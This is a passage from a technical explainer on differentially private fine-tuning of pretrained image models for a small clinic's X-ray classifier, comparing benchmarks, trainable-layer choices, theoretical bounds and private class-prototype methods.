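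Image collections have similar problems. ImageNet contains nudity and pictures of children. The creators of TinyImages, the source of CIFAR-10, withdrew it after others found offensive images in it. LAION-5B, which includes LAION-2B, went offline because it contained links to child sexual abuse material.

Berrada and colleagues don't regard the lack of protection for pretraining data as a major limitation, since non-sensitive public datasets are widely available. That holds only if developers use such datasets, and much of the progress has come from huge collections that nobody has checked. For the clinic, the practical risk is modest if its backbone is already public, because anyone can attack the pretraining data without the clinic's help. The objection applies more strongly to the label "differentially private", and a clinic that uses it for its classifier should say whose data the guarantee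 covers. This matters more when the backbone was pretrained on X-rays, because those images come from patients too. One of the MIMIC-CXR networks in the 2026 study addressed this problem directly by using differentially private pretraining.

### A benchmark of medical images

Tramèr and Kamath later helped build the kind of benchmark their paper had called for. The benchmark, by Mokhtari and colleagues, uses CheXpert, in which an X-ray can show any combination of five conditions, and EyePACS, the collection of retinal photographs behind VTAB-1k's Retinopathy. Results are comparable only between models that use the same public data, so the benchmark has separate categories for no public data, ImageNet, LAION-2B and "anything goes". A public leaderboard lists the privacy budget and accountant for each result, and marks a result as verified only after someone else has reproduced it and checked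 the privacy proof.

The first results include three kinds of model. A ScatterNet computes features with fixed mathematical filters and needs no pretraining. A Wide-ResNet is a conventional image network, here either trained from scratch or pretrained on ImageNet. ViT-G/14 is a very large vision transformer pretrained on LAION-2B. It stays frozen while a small two-layer network learns from its features.

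| Dataset | Model | Public data | Epsilon = 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | ScatterNet | none | 78.2 | 79.2 | 79.2 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| CheXpert | Wide-ResNet, All | none | 76.9 | 77.8 | 77.9 | 78.7 | 87.3 |
| CheXpert | Wide-ResNet, Head | ImageNet | 75.0 | 75.3 | 75.3 | 75.5 | 75.9 |
| CheXpert | Wide-ResNet, All | ImageNet | 78.5 | 79.4 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 87.6 |
| CheXpert | ViT-G/14 | LAION-2B | 80.6 | 81.8 | 82.3 | 82.3 | 82.3 |
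| EyePACS | ScatterNet | none | 63.7 | 66.4 | 66.6 | 67.4 | 69.3 |
| EyePACS | Wide-ResNet, All | none | 55.5 | 56.5 | 57.1 | 57.7 | 62.0 |
| EyePACS | Wide-ResNet, Head | ImageNet | 67.7 | 68.7 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 73.2 |
| EyePACS | Wide-ResNet, All | ImageNet | 69.3 | 79.2 | 79.8 | 80.8 | 83.6 |
| EyePACS | ViT-G/14 | LAION-2B | 65.5 | 70.3 | 71.7 | 72.3 | 73.4 |

*Test AUC in percent, from the result tables of Mokhtari and colleagues. The ScatterNet rows train a small convolutional network on the fixed features.*

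Pretraining helps much more on EyePACS than on CheXpert. On EyePACS at epsilon = 1, starting from ImageNet raises the Wide-ResNet's AUC from 55.5% to 69.3%. On CheXpert it adds only 1.6 points, and a ScatterNet trained without public images does about as well. LAION-2B gives the highest private AUC on CheXpert up to epsilon = 5, while ImageNet gives the highest on EyePACS.

The quality of pretraining can matter as much as how similar the pretraining images are to the private ones. The Wide-ResNet was pretrained on ImageNet images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, which prepared it poorly for reading chest X-rays at 224 × 224, so its result doesn't mean ImageNet is nearly useless for X-rays. Using a stronger network and the larger ImageNet-21K, Berrada and colleagues reached 86.3% on CheXpert at epsilon = 1, almost eight points above the pretrained Wide-ResNet and higher than any private result in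 the table.

Mokhtari and colleagues also tested whether methods developed on CIFAR-10 carry over to other datasets. Without pretraining, De and colleagues had raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 50.8% to 79.7% by adding five techniques one after another. Mokhtari and colleagues added the same techniques in the same order at epsilon = 3 and kept each one only if it helped.

Of the techniques that helped on CIFAR-10, normalizing the features carried over best to medical images, raising the AUC of a linear classifier on ViT-G/14 features from 66.5% to 72.0% on EyePACS. Larger batches helped in 80% of the CheXpert experiments but mostly not on EyePACS, perhaps because the number of passes through the data was fixed, which left too few training steps on the smaller dataset. Weight standardization, which rescales the weights of convolutional layers, helped the ScatterNet on CheXpert and slightly hurt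 it on EyePACS. Training on several altered copies of each image improved results in most CheXpert experiments but worsened them on EyePACS. Averaging the parameters over recent training steps helped only occasionally. Many of these changes are smaller than one point, so the safest conclusion is that success on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence that a technique will work on medical images.

Neither dataset is few-shot. CheXpert has more than 1,000 times as many images as the clinic, and even the rarest of EyePACS's five grades has about 700 training images. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure what happens when unfamiliar private images are also scarce, as the clinic's are. The clinic could get a better estimate by fine-tuning at its intended epsilon on small samples from CheXpert, with about 40 images per condition. This would use none of its own scans or privacy budget.

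## Which layers to train

A clinic that cannot collect more scans can still choose how much of the network to train. Training only the head leaves the backbone's features unchanged, even if they suit X-rays poorly. The features can adapt if the clinic trains more of the network, but DP-SGD then adds noise to the gradient of every extra parameter. Theorists disagree about how much harm that noise does, and in experiments the best choice depends on the privacy budget, the number of shots and the task.

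### What each option changes

ViT-B summarizes an image in 768 numbers. For each class, the head computes a score by multiplying each number by a weight, summing the results and adding a constant. With the clinic's five conditions, Head therefore trains 3,845 parameters. If the backbone gives two conditions the same features, no choice of weights can separate them. All also trains the backbone's 85.8 million parameters, so it can in principle learn new features.

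FiLM, short for feature-wise linear modulation, lies between the two. Throughout the backbone, normalization layers bring the activations (the intermediate numbers that the network computes) to a standard mean and spread. Each layer then multiplies every activation a by a scale γ and adds an offset β:

FiLM(a) = γ · a + β.

FiLM fine-tunes the pretrained γ and β and freezes the rest of the backbone. A larger γ gives a feature more influence on later layers, and a γ near zero removes it. The filters that compute the features don't change, so FiLM mostly reweights what the backbone already detects. But because it does this in many layers, later layers receive new inputs and can produce combinations of features that the pretrained network never did.

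ViT-B has 25 normalization layers, each with 768 scales and 768 offsets, for a total of 38,400 parameters, or 0.04% of the backbone. In ResNet-50, Tobaben and colleagues trained only the normalization layers that follow a 3 × 3 convolution and the last one before the head, which together have 11,648 of the 23.5 million parameters, or 0.05%. These counts exclude the head, which can have more parameters than the trained normalization layers. With 100 classes, the head has about 77,000 parameters on ViT-B and 205,000 on ResNet-50.

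### The case for training fewer parameters

DP-SGD adds independent noise with the same standard deviation to every entry of the gradient, so the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of d, the number of trained parameters. Clipping limits each example's gradient to a length of R, so the averaged gradient is at most R long however many parameters are trained. For 100 full-dataset steps at epsilon = 1, the clinic has to add noise with a standard deviation of 0.19 R to every entry of its averaged gradient. The noise vector is then about 12 R long with Head, 39 R with FiLM and 1,760 R with All.

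Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, proved that in the worst case no private method can avoid a penalty for dimension. Up to constant factors, the best achievable result is

excess loss ≈ G · D · √(d · log(1/δ)) / (N · ε).

The excess loss is how far the average training loss ends up above its minimum. G is the largest gradient one example can have, and D is the diameter of the region the parameters must lie in.

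Within that region the loss can't vary by more than G · D, so a bound above this value is uninformative. For the clinic's 200 scans at epsilon = 1 and a delta of 0.005, the formula gives 0.7 G · D for Head, 2.4 G · D for FiLM and 107 G · D for All, ignoring the constants. If fine-tuning were as hard as the worst case, training all of ViT-B on 200 scans would not work.

The theorem assumes that the loss is convex, that each example's loss has a bounded gradient, and that the parameters stay in a bounded region. Convexity means that the loss has no poor local minima where training can get stuck. Training a linear head with the usual loss is a convex problem, but training a backbone isn't. The lower bound also applies only to the hardest problems that meet these premises, and fine-tuning a well-pretrained network may be much easier.

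The measurements suggest that the formula overstates how many more examples All needs than Head. On CIFAR-100, where the head has about 77,000 parameters, the formula implies that All needs 33 times as many examples as Head for the same excess loss. In practice, All needed only 16% more to reach 78.7% accuracy at epsilon = 1. The comparison somewhat favors All, because the best model it can find is better than Head's, but that seems unlikely to explain most of the difference.

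### Gradients that lie in a few directions

A short calculation shows how extra parameters could be almost harmless. Suppose training reaches a minimum of the loss, except that noise has left an independent random error with standard deviation τ in each of the d parameters. On average, these errors raise the loss by about

½ · τ² · (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_d),

where h_j is the curvature of the loss in parameter j, or how sharply the loss rises when that parameter moves away from its best value. If every parameter has the same curvature, the damage grows in proportion to d. If the loss is nearly flat in most of them, adding another million flat parameters costs almost nothing. The noisy class means showed something similar, since only noise in the direction of a test image's features affected its score.

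Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?*, turned this kind of argument into a theorem about gradients. For every number k, they look for the k directions that capture most of the gradient and write G_k for the largest part that can remain outside them. An ordinary bounded-gradient condition says only that no G_k exceeds G. They require G_k to shrink at least as fast as G/k^c, for some c greater than 1/2. The excess loss of DP-SGD is then at most about

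G · D · ( √log(1/δ) / (N · ε) )^(2c/(1+2c)),

and d no longer appears. Here D is the distance from the starting point to the best parameters, so good pretraining lowers the bound by starting training closer to its goal. In return, the bound falls more slowly as data accumulate. With c = 1 the exponent is 2/3, so doubling N × ε reduces the bound by a factor of 1.6 instead of 2.

This doesn't contradict the 2014 result, because the assumptions differ. Li and colleagues still assume a convex loss with bounded gradients, but they add the condition on directions and replace the bounded region with a small penalty for moving away from the starting point. Removing the region matters because when training has to stay inside it, the worst-case dependence on d remains even for losses whose gradients lie in only a few directions.

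Li and colleagues tested whether real fine-tuning meets the condition, using a language model. They fine-tuned DistilRoBERTa at epsilon = 8 to classify the sentiment of sentences, training about 7 million parameters in its attention layers. Accuracy was about 90%, compared with 92% without privacy. They collected the gradients from 2,000 training steps and found the directions that explained most of their variation. When they trained again with the gradients restricted to the top 100 directions, while still adding noise in all 7 million dimensions, the model performed as well as before.

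That experiment is good evidence that most of the 7 million directions carried little useful signal, but it doesn't establish the theorem's condition. The directions' singular values, which measure their strength, fell roughly as k^−0.6. If that rate continued, the part of a typical gradient outside the top k directions would shrink only as k^−0.1, much too slowly for the theorem. Some of the spread across directions probably comes from the random choice of batches, which doesn't affect the full-dataset gradient used in the theorem. Li and colleagues say that they have not fully validated the condition. The theorem also assumes a convex loss, which deep networks don't have, and an image classifier with ten examples per class might behave differently from a language model with a large training set.

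### How good the features have to be for a private head

Even a head can have too many parameters if the features are poor. Wang and colleagues, whose error bound has one term for privacy and one for sampling, also worked out how close the features of a class must be to each other. Their starting point is neural collapse, a pattern in which the features of a fully trained classifier gather around one ideal point per class, with the points spread as far apart as possible. They define the feature shift β as the largest difference, in any single entry, between an image's feature vector and the ideal point for its class. (This β has nothing to do with FiLM's offset.)

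For two classes, p features and one noisy step on the full dataset, the number of examples needed for privacy is proportional to 1 + β²p. If β is below 1/√p, this factor is at most 2 and dimension hardly matters. If β is above 1/√p, the number of examples needed grows with p. The proof assumes that the shifts are random and average to zero within each class.

On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues measured a typical shift of about 0.10 for a vision transformer and 0.20 for a ResNet-50. Both shifts exceed the threshold, which is 0.036 for the transformer's 768 features and 0.022 for the ResNet's 2,048. Under the bound, the transformer needs about 9 times as many examples as it would with perfect features, and the ResNet needs 83 times as many. These factors are surely too pessimistic, because the bound allows every entry to be off by as much as the worst one. In Wang and colleagues' experiments,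 the size of the transformer's feature vector affected private accuracy on CIFAR-10 only after they perturbed the features slightly.

Private training also requires better features than non-private training. If the entries of the shift are independent, the non-private threshold rises to 1/p^(1/4), or 0.19 for 768 features. A shift of 0.10 is below that threshold but well above the private one.

A head can also have fewer inputs. Wang and colleagues recommend principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the features vary most and discards the others. With C classes, the ideal points span only C − 1 directions, so in theory the clinic could reduce 768 features to four for its five conditions. Finding the directions from public X-rays uses none of the clinic's privacy budget. However, the public images must vary in the same ways as the clinic's conditions, and using directions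 from ordinary photographs might discard the information that distinguishes those conditions.

### Linear probing and full fine-tuning

Researchers often call Head "linear probing" and All "full fine-tuning". *On the Convergence of Differentially-Private Fine-tuning* (Ke, Hou and colleagues, 2024) compares the two in a network with two linear layers. The first layer turns m inputs into k features, and the second turns those features into one number. The paper models private training as a continuous process with random noise of constant strength σ, and it leaves out clipping.

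After long training, their bound on the loss from linear probing is

γ + k · σ²,

where γ is the lowest loss that any head could reach on the frozen features. The bound for full fine-tuning has no γ, because the features can change, but its noise term grows at least in proportion to m · σ². Linear probing therefore has the better bound when the features are good or the noise is large. Full fine-tuning has the better one when the features are poor and the noise is small. The γ in this model plays the part that transfer difficulty plays in the experiments.

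Both results are upper limits on the loss, so they can't prove that either method is better, as Ke and colleagues acknowledge. The analysis also assumes at least as many examples as input dimensions, which a few-shot image dataset never has if the inputs are pixels.

Based on the model, a good compromise may be to train the head first and then the whole network. This should help because Tobaben and colleagues start the head's weights at zero, and an error signal can reach the backbone only through those weights. At the first step, every image's gradient for the backbone is zero, but DP-SGD still adds noise to it. DP-Adam makes this worse because it rescales each parameter's update by the size of its recent gradients, so its first update moves all 85.8 million backbone parameters by a full step in random directions. If the head is trained first, its weights are no longer zero when backbone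 training begins, so the backbone gets a real gradient from the start.

Ke and colleagues tested the compromise on several networks. The table shows their results for a ResNet-50 privately fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 for ten passes through the data. The middle column gives the result of training the head for five passes and the whole network for five.

| Noise scale | Head | Head, then All | All |
|---|---|---|---|
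| 0 | 82.4 | 95.5 | 96.8 |
| 0.1 | 61.3 | 69.6 | 69.9 |
| 0.3 | 61.1 | 66.1 | 53.3 |
| 0.5 | 61.1 | 60.8 | 40.7 |
| 1.0 | 60.4 | 59.8 | 30.9 |

*Test accuracy in percent, from the results of Ke and colleagues.*

As the theory predicts, the best method changes from All to the compromise to Head as the noise increases. A small transformer was tested on STL-10, a set of everyday photographs with 500 labelled training images per class. The compromise was slightly ahead of All without noise and still led at low noise. At the highest noise level, Head was best with 93.2% accuracy, while All fell to 53.9%.

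Accuracy in the Head column drops by 21 points at the lowest noise level but then hardly changes when the noise grows tenfold. Something other than noise must cause most of that drop, perhaps clipping combined with a choice of only three learning rates. Better tuning might therefore shift the noise levels at which the ranking changes. The results also use noise scales instead of privacy budgets, so they don't show at which epsilon a developer should switch to training different layers.

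### The averages on VTAB-1k

VTAB-1k allows a comparison at fixed budgets, because Tobaben and colleagues ran all three options on it with both backbones.

| Backbone | Trainable layers | Epsilon = 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Head | 29.4 | 37.5 | 45.7 | 50.8 | 59.9 |
| ViT-B | FiLM | 28.8 | 38.0 | 47.1 | 53.6 | 68.9 |
| ViT-B | All | 26.1 | 34.3 | 43.8 | 51.8 | 71.3 |
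| ResNet-50 | Head | 27.6 | 34.7 | 43.0 | 48.1 | 58.9 |
| ResNet-50 | FiLM | 27.9 | 35.1 | 42.7 | 49.2 | 66.7 |
| ResNet-50 | All | 20.8 | 25.2 | 31.2 | 36.4 | 71.7 |

*Average test accuracy over the 19 datasets, in percent, from Tobaben and colleagues.*

Without privacy, accuracy rises with the number of trained parameters on both backbones. On ViT-B, this order reverses at epsilon = 1, where Head is slightly ahead of FiLM and All is last. At epsilon = 8, FiLM leads and All is a point ahead of Head. Tobaben and colleagues say that All performs worst with privacy, which is true at every budget for ResNet-50 but not for ViT-B at epsilon = 8.

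These averages partly support both sides of the dispute. Privacy at epsilon = 8 lowers accuracy on ViT-B by 9 points for Head, 15 for FiLM and 20 for All, so the options that train more parameters do lose more accuracy. But the losses are far from proportional to √d. With ten classes, going from Head to FiLM multiplies the number of trained parameters by six, and going from FiLM to All multiplies it by nearly 2,000. The second step lowers private accuracy on ViT-B by only a few points.

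Parameter count explains the difference between the two backbones even less well. ResNet-50 has just over a quarter of ViT-B's parameters, so the worst-case formula predicts about half the excess loss when all parameters are trainable. Yet All's accuracy on ResNet-50 falls from 71.7% to 36.4% at epsilon = 8. Tobaben and colleagues see their results as support for Li and colleagues' view that the number of parameters has little effect. The results for FiLM, and for All on ViT-B, do support that view. But the ResNet-50 results show that training all parameters can still greatly reduce accuracy, for a reason that parameter count doesn't explain.

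### How the ranking changes with the task

The best choice of layers depends on the kind of task, which the overall average doesn't show. At epsilon = 8 on ViT-B, All is the worst choice for natural photographs and specialized images, and the best for structured tasks.

| Group of datasets | Head | FiLM | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 60.8 | 64.1 | 56.3 |
| Specialized | 79.1 | 77.8 | 73.6 |
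| Structured | 27.9 | 32.2 | 36.0 |

*Average test accuracy in percent, ViT-B at epsilon = 8, from the same study.*

The eight structured datasets have high transfer difficulty, and All gives the highest accuracy on seven of them. On dSprites, where the model has to find a shape's position, Head reaches 9.4%, FiLM 29.8% and All 37.6%. On CIFAR-100, Head reaches 49.9%, FiLM 52.9% and All 36.2%. Transfer difficulty measures how much All gains over Head without privacy, so its link with the private ranking follows partly from the definition. The result still matters because it shows that the gain persists when noise is added for privacy.

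At epsilon = 1, noise hides most of the signal, and training more than the head mostly doesn't help. All isn't clearly ahead on any of the 19 datasets, and FiLM beats Head on ten and loses to it on nine. Most of these differences are smaller than the variation between runs. The largest is on Caltech101, a set of photographs of 101 kinds of object, where Head scores 20.8% and FiLM 11.7%.

On ResNet-50, All has the highest accuracy on only two of the eight structured datasets at epsilon = 8. Whether a rule such as "train everything if transfer difficulty is high" holds therefore depends on the backbone as well as the budget.

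### How the ranking changes with the number of examples

More shots change the ranking in much the same way as a larger budget.

| Dataset | Shots | Head, ε = 1 | FiLM, ε = 1 | All, ε = 1 | Head, ε = 8 | FiLM, ε = 8 | All, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 30.3 | 23.8 | 18.8 | 74.7 | 71.5 | 54.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 90.6 | 89.6 | 84.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 96.4 | 96.9 | 95.3 | 97.1 | 97.6 | 98.1 |
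| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 5.7 | 5.1 | 3.4 | 51.9 | 53.3 | 18.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 70.9 | 71.6 | 62.7 | 85.4 | 88.1 | 86.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 85.1 | 89.4 | 85.7 | 88.5 | 92.3 | 91.2 |
| SVHN | 100 | 15.5 | 17.0 | 14.1 | 29.6 | 53.4 | 36.6 |
| SVHN | 500 | 31.1 | 43.7 | 33.5 | 46.3 | 83.7 | 84.4 |

*Test accuracy in percent, ViT-B, from Tobaben and colleagues.*

On CIFAR-10, Head is the most accurate with ten shots at both budgets, and All is the most accurate with 100 or more shots at epsilon = 8. The best configurations differ very little in accuracy because the frozen features are already good. De and colleagues also found that training all layers worked best on CIFAR-10 with the full 5,000 images per class.

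On SVHN, Head soon reaches a limit even without privacy. With 500 shots, non-private Head is only 52.6% accurate, while FiLM, which can adapt the model's features, reaches 68.6% at epsilon = 2. Private FiLM also slightly outperforms non-private Head on CIFAR-100, where FiLM with 500 shots reaches 89.4% at epsilon = 1 and Head reaches 88.4%.

FiLM is rarely far behind the best option in these results, whereas Head fails on difficult tasks and All fails when the signal is weak, so FiLM is a sensible default for ViT-B. The clinic, which has 40 scans per condition and images unlike ordinary photographs, mainly needs to know whether its privacy budget is large enough for FiLM to improve on Head. At epsilon = 1 it may not be. The clinic can check by comparing the two on public X-rays.

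### What the comparison cannot separate

Head, FiLM and All differ in how many parameters they train, which parts of the network they train, and how they use the clipping bound. DP-SGD clips the gradient of all trained parameters together. Suppose that, for one image, the head's part of the gradient has length 1 and the backbone's part has length 3, so the whole gradient has length of about 3.2. If the clipping bound is 1, the head's part keeps its full length when only the head is trained, but shrinks to 0.32 when everything is trained. In this calculation, the shrinkage depends on the length of the backbone's gradient, not on the number of backbone parameters. The noise in each entry stays the same, so the head learns from a signal about a third as strong when everything is trained.

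This could help explain why All does so much worse on ResNet-50, if that network's backbone gradients are longer. Tobaben and colleagues don't report gradient lengths, so their results can't confirm it.

Tuning is another possible explanation. Each option got 20 trials, but All's results are the least steady, so it seems to need more. On Pets, a set of cat and dog breeds, its accuracy with ResNet-50 fell from 32.4% at epsilon = 4 to 24.7% at epsilon = 8. The search also kept the learning rate constant within each run, and a schedule that lowers it over time might help All most.

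More tuning would take a lot of compute. Tuning, training and testing ViT-B on one VTAB-1k dataset took about 1.3 GPU hours for Head, 2.4 for FiLM and 6.5 for All. For a developer with a fixed amount of compute, this difference is a reason to prefer FiLM, even if a perfectly tuned All would be as accurate.

A cleaner experiment would train random subsets of the backbone's parameters, from a few thousand to all of them, and adjust the clipping so that the head always received the same signal. If accuracy then fell steadily as the subset grew, the number of parameters would be the cause.

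### Other small sets of parameters

FiLM is one of many ways to adapt a network by training a small part of it. Tobaben and colleagues chose it because it is simple, accurate and small. They expect other adapters to show the same overall trends, but didn't test any. The table lists the main alternatives and the experiments that tested them with differential privacy.

| Method | What it trains | Private experiments |
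|---|---|---|
| FiLM | scales and offsets in normalization layers | few-shot images, 1 to 500 per class |
| Sparse fine-tuning (Luo and colleagues) | a small subset of the weights | few-shot images, one small backbone |
| DP-BiTFiT | bias terms only | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, not few-shot |
| DP-MicroAdam | all parameters, about 1% per step | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, not few-shot |
| LoRA | small matrices added to existing weights | language models |
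| Prompts | extra inputs to a frozen network | language models |

FiLM and the sparse method are the only methods in this list with few-shot results. In 2021, Luo and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-18 on miniImageNet, a small public dataset, and then fine-tuned a sparse subset of its parameters. Their network and pretraining dataset are too small to show how sparse training would compare with FiLM on a modern network.

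DP-BiTFiT trains the bias terms, the constants that a network's layers add to their outputs. These include FiLM's offsets but not its scales, so bias training can shift a feature but can't directly amplify it. A network the size of ViT-B has about 100,000 bias terms, more than twice the number of parameters that FiLM trains.

*DP-MicroAdam* (Hudişteanu, Kalinin and Cyffers, 2025) clips the gradients and adds noise to every entry, as usual. It then updates the model with only the largest 1% or so of the noisy entries and saves the rest, in compressed form, to add to the next step's gradient. Because the selection happens after the noise is added, it uses no privacy budget, but it also doesn't reduce the noise required.

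DP-MicroAdam reached 83.6% accuracy when fine-tuning DeiT-Base, a transformer about as large as ViT-B, on CIFAR-100 at epsilon = 8. SPARTA, another sparse method, reached 80.4%, DP-BiTFiT reached 78.5%, and fine-tuning without privacy reached 90.5%. On CIFAR-10, the three private methods were within a percentage point of each other. With the smallest DeiT model, SPARTA did best on CIFAR-10, at 93.8% compared with 92.5% for DP-MicroAdam.

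DP-MicroAdam's advantage may not carry over to few-shot training. In a network with 86 million parameters, about 860,000 entries of pure noise lie more than 2.6 standard deviations from zero, enough to fill the 1% that the optimizer selects, so a weak signal has to build up over many steps before it can be selected. When Hudişteanu and colleagues trained a network from scratch on CIFAR-10, DP-MicroAdam was slightly more accurate than DP-SGD at epsilon = 8 but less accurate at epsilon = 2 (50.5% compared with 52.4%). Their convergence guarantee still contains terms that grow with the number of parameters.

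FiLM reached 92.3% on ViT-B at epsilon = 8 with 500 images per class, the whole CIFAR-100 training set. That is nine points higher than DP-MicroAdam, but it isn't a fair comparison of the two methods because ViT-B was pretrained on a larger dataset. Still, the two set-ups are almost equally accurate without privacy, at 90.9% and 90.5%, and only DP-MicroAdam's accuracy falls when training is private.

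LoRA freezes each large weight matrix and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. A 768 × 768 matrix has about 590,000 weights, while a rank-4 addition to it has only 6,144 trainable parameters. The results with differential privacy come from text models. In *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Yu, Naik and colleagues (2021) combined parameter-efficient training with larger models and better privacy accounting, and came close to non-private performance.

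Visual prompting freezes every weight and trains extra input vectors that the transformer processes along with the image. Ten such vectors in ViT-B would have 7,680 parameters, a fifth as many as FiLM. Results for prefix-tuning, a similar method for text, suggest that size is a poor basis for choosing an adapter. *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025) reports good trade-offs between privacy and performance in language models for LoRA and full fine-tuning, but a severe loss of performance for prefix-tuning, which trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning.

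## Class prototypes and zero-shot classification

Head, FiLM and All train on the private images over many steps, and each step needs fresh noise. A developer can avoid this repeated noise by releasing one noisy quantity per class, or by using no private images at all. A private classifier should be at least as accurate as a model that uses none of the clinic's scans, since otherwise it uses up privacy budget without improving accuracy.

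### A private mean for each class

Wahdany and colleagues represent each class by one point in feature space, its prototype, and give a new image the label of the closest prototype. Their method, Differentially Private Prototype Learning, has two variants. The first uses noisy class means like those described earlier. For a class of n images, with feature vectors clipped to length r, the prototype is

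p = (1/n) · Σ xᵢ + Gaussian noise with variance 2r²/(n²ρ) in every entry.

Here ρ is the budget under zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), which describes privacy leakage with a single number. For Gaussian noise, ρ equals μ²/2, where μ is the privacy parameter in Gaussian differential privacy.

This formula adds twice as much noise as necessary. One extra image can move a class mean by up to 2r/n, but it moves the class sum by at most r. A classifier that uses cosine similarity compares only directions, so it works equally well with sums. In their 2024 work on label lists, Tobaben and colleagues release noisy sums because a mean would also require a private count of each class's images.

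Prototypes also need a list of classes that doesn't come from the private data. A private algorithm can produce such a list by adding noise to each class's size and dropping the small classes, but this removes the rare conditions that a clinic may care about most. Tobaben and colleagues calculate that even the best such algorithm, at epsilon = 1 and a delta of 0.0000001, drops a class with fewer than 13 images at least 99% of the time. A public list, such as a standard set of diagnostic codes, avoids the problem and uses no privacy budget.

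### Choosing a public image as the prototype

The second variant uses a real public image as each class's prototype. Wahdany and colleagues take their candidates from ImageNet's 1.28 million training images and ignore the labels. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute feature vectors for all private and public images with the same frozen encoder.
2. For each class, score every public image by adding up 1 + its cosine similarity to each private image in the class. Clip each term to a range from d_min to d_max.
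3. Pick one public image at random, with probability proportional to exp(ε · score / (d_max − d_min)).
4. Use that image's feature vector as the prototype for the class.

Step 3 is the exponential mechanism, a standard way to make a private choice from a fixed list. If the clinic adds one scan, the extra term multiplies each candidate's weight by a factor that varies by at most e^ε between candidates, so no candidate's probability can change by more than a factor of e^ε in either direction. The guarantee is therefore "pure" differential privacy (δ = 0). It covers all the classes together, as with noisy means.

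The chosen feature vector contains no noise. Noise can only lead the algorithm to pick an unsuitable image, and this risk falls very quickly as the product of epsilon and shots grows. Suppose that one public image in 1,280 suits a condition, roughly the share of a single ImageNet class, and that suitable images average 0.2 higher in cosine similarity to the clinic's scans. With an unclipped range of 2 and 40 scans, the algorithm picks a suitable image 4% of the time at epsilon = 1, 70% at epsilon = 2 and almost always at epsilon = 4. Clipping the terms to a range of width 1 would help as much as doubling epsilon if it preserved the differences between images.

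### Converting the budgets

The published comparisons put every method on the same ρ scale. Public prototypes with a pure budget of ε satisfy zCDP with ρ = ε²/8. The graphs also show an "equivalent" epsilon of √(2ρ), which is easy to mistake for the true epsilon. A value of 1 on that axis corresponds to a true epsilon of 2 for public prototypes. For noisy means and full-batch DP-SGD, it corresponds to μ = 1, which is an epsilon of about 4.4 at a delta of 0.00001.

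| ρ | Epsilon, public prototypes | Epsilon, Gaussian methods | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Food101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.2 | 0.34 | 91.5 | 36.4 | 19.1 |
| 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.73 | 91.3 | 70.5 | 53.7 |
| 0.125 | 1 | 2.0 | 91.3 | 72.2 | 59.2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.4 | 91.3 | 72.8 | 66.2 |

*Accuracy of public prototypes in percent, from Wahdany and colleagues, apparently on balanced data. Delta is zero for public prototypes and 0.00001 for the Gaussian methods.*

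CIFAR-100 accuracy nearly doubles between epsilon = 0.2 and 0.4 and then hardly changes, as the calculation for the clinic would suggest. These datasets have hundreds or thousands of images per class. CIFAR-100 has 500, so at an epsilon of 0.4 the product of epsilon and images per class is 200. With 40 scans per condition, the clinic would need an epsilon of 5 to reach the same product.

### Results on imbalanced data

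Wahdany and colleagues tested four encoders (a ResNet-50 and the vision transformers ViT-B-16, ViT-L-16 and ViT-H-14) on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Food101 and STL-10. They removed training images so that class sizes fell exponentially, with the largest class 1, 10, 50 or 100 times the size of the smallest. At a ratio of 100, CIFAR-100's classes range from five to 500 images, with a median of 50. The test sets stayed balanced, so rare classes counted as much as common ones. Privacy budgets ranged from 0.01 to 100 on the "equivalent" epsilon axis.

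With the ViT-H-14 encoder on CIFAR-100, public prototypes beat a DP-SGD linear head at every privacy budget when the classes were imbalanced. Noisy means did worse than both at small budgets but better than public prototypes at larger ones. A private least-squares solver did best on balanced data, but the prototypes outperformed it as the imbalance grew. They also mostly beat DPSGD-Global-Adapt, a version of DP-SGD for imbalanced data.

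The advantage was clearest for the smallest quarter of the classes. At a ratio of 50, where the rarest CIFAR-100 class has ten images, the prototypes were much more accurate than all three baselines on these classes. A head trained on all the images together tends to favour common classes, whereas a prototype classifier doesn't weight classes by how common they are. The noise is still a problem for a rare class, since having hundreds of images in other classes doesn't make a mean of ten images more reliable.

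Wahdany and colleagues also ran a preliminary comparison with FiLM on CIFAR-100 at a class-imbalance ratio of 100. At epsilon = 2, public prototypes reached 70.0% accuracy and FiLM reached 45.2%. In the 2023 few-shot study, FiLM reached 69.1% at the same privacy budget, with a smaller backbone and 50 images in every class. FiLM's lower accuracy in the preliminary comparison is therefore probably due to the uneven classes, and perhaps also to lighter tuning.

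Prototypes depend heavily on the encoder because they can't adapt its features. No method gave satisfactory results with the ResNet-50. On Food101, the dataset least like the pretraining images, the baselines beat the prototypes when the encoder was a ResNet-50 or ViT-B-16. Prototypes may therefore do poorly on the clinic's X-rays, which are even less like ordinary photographs.

### Where gradient training overtakes prototypes

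Nobody has compared public prototypes with gradient training while varying the number of shots on balanced data, so there is no measured crossover. An upper limit is possible, though, because a single public image describes a class imperfectly. Even without privacy, public prototypes reach only 74.0% on CIFAR-100 with ViT-H-14. Interpolating the 2023 results for FiLM on ViT-B, gradient training passes 74.0% at these points:

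| Epsilon | Shots at which FiLM reaches 74.0% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 127 |
| 2 | 68 |
| 4 | 37 |
| 8 | 23 |

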